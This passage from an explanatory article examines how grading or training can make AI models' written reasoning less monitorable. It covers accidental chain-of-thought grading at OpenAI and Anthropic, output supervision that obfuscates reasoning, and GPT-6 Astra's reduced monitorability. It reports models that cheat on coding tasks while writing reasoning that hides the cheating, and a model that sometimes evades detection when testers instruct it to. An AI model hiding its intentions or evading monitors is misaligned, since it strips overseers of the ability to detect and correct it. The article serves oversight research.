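Redwood estimates that a few hours of work should have uncovered the 8% error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in time to protect Mythos Preview. It thinks that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have been enough. The chance that none of the 100 would be affected is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would have missed the smaller error, which had a rate of 0.01%, about 99% of the time.

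Redwood also proposes an automatic check, in which developers change only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and see whether the grader's score changes. The check could cover far more attempts than a person could read.

The effect on the Claude models is unclear. Redwood says the exposure significantly reduces confidence that their reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave, but it doesn't report how large the effect is. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He doesn't think the accidents are the main reason, and suspects that Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, so training on the answers also affects the reasoning.

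OpenAI investigated its own case more closely and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores. It also found that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, which was also affected, and again found no effect on the monitorability score.

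Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged this evidence moderately strong. The reviewer said it removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had given him about the risk of deploying the models. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning dangerous goals or similarly worrying things. A monitorability score could miss that change if such remarks were already very rare.

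OpenAI's measurements couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, 1.5% of the run is 150 billion tokens, and a 1% effect on those would put about as much pressure on the reasoning as 1.5 billion tokens of training in which the reasoning determined the whole score.

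That assumes pressure grows in proportion to exposure, which Redwood considers reasonable but unproven. In OpenAI's experiments, similar or larger amounts of exposure did not change several properties of the reasoning. The reviewer found these experiments convincing for the properties tested, but wanted others on rare admissions of misaligned goals.

### Training on answers can also change the reasoning

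Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it from the effects of training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes two ways this protection can fail. First, a model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, reasoning that looks safe may make a safe-looking answer more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

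The second effect follows from how a model writes. If c is the reasoning and y is the answer, then

log P(c, y) = log P(c) + log P(y given c)

Reinforcement learning multiplies the gradient of this whole expression by the reward. Even if the grader bases the reward only on y, the expression still includes log P(c), so the reward also changes how likely the reasoning is.

Suppose a model reasons openly about a shortcut in half of its attempts and writes bland reasoning in the other half. If the grader approves 60% of the answers that follow open reasoning and 90% of those that follow bland reasoning, training will make bland reasoning more common, even if the grader never reads the reasoning.

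*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also introduces two mitigations, one for each effect. Together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Developers can therefore avoid some of the damage, but they have to do more than restrict what the grader reads.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with a KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, wrote reasoning that didn't match its cheating, while the model trained without the penalty reasoned about the cheating openly. This may be because the reference model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the regularisation which kept Cundy and Gleave's models more honest can also make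 written reasoning less reliable.

### OpenAI's grader rule and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Following it would prevent accidents like the one with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but wouldn't address the indirect effects of training on answers.

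The same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes avoid detection when testers instruct it to. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also found that Astra, though harder to monitor, violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

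Earlier evidence was more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported on tests of whether models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI considered the low score a good sign, because a model that can't control its reasoning should have trouble disguising it.

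By September, according to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% for this kind of control, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The 0.3% figure may not be directly comparable because it applies to one length of reasoning, but the increase from Sol to Astra is large.

The safety overview doesn't give a cause for the decline. Forkast points to recurrent depth, a design that lets a model run its activations through the same layers several times, and says it makes Astra's internal traces less legible. With more computation between written tokens, less of the model's reasoning would appear in the text. If this is the cause, keeping the reasoning away from graders would not have prevented the decline.

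### Applying this record to internals

A ban on training on internals would be harder to break by accident than a ban on training on written reasoning. Written reasoning is in the same transcript as the answer, so one wrong setting can pass it to a grader. Activations affect the reward only if someone builds a connection between the two.

But companies are starting to build some of the necessary parts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, first with activation probes and then with models that examine the reasoning and actions. The system alerts people, who can intervene. If they used the alerts to discard attempts or repair training tasks, the probes would influence what the model learned.

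Developers could look for such leaks by adapting Redwood's automatic check. They would keep the text of each attempt the same, replace the probe readings with random numbers, and rerun the code that sets rewards and selects data. If the rewards or selected data changed, that would show that the readings affect training. The check would miss decisions that people make after reading an alert, so developers would have to log those separately.

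A ban would also need regular measurements, because a held-out tool can get worse even when nobody breaks the rule. OpenAI had monitorability scores from the affected stages of training, so it could argue that its accident had done little harm. For held-out tools that read a model's internals, developers could keep a fixed set of cases with known hidden behaviour and test the tools on them at each stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company already evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

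Such measurements could become targets. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want the criteria for passing a first capability threshold to focus on monitorability. A company that needed a good score to continue would have a reason to adjust training until it got one, so an evaluator would need some cases the company had never used.

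The record with written reasoning doesn't show how easily training would damage tools that read activations, since developers can fit new probes after training. But a working activation tool is more valuable when a model's written reasoning is less informative. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

Outsiders would also need enough information to judge whether a company had followed the rule. Redwood Research wrote that OpenAI's evidence would not have convinced a reader who suspected selective reporting, partly because the company keeps the scale of its training secret. To check a rule about model internals, reviewers would need to know which tools had influenced training, how strongly and for how long, and to run the held-out tests themselves.
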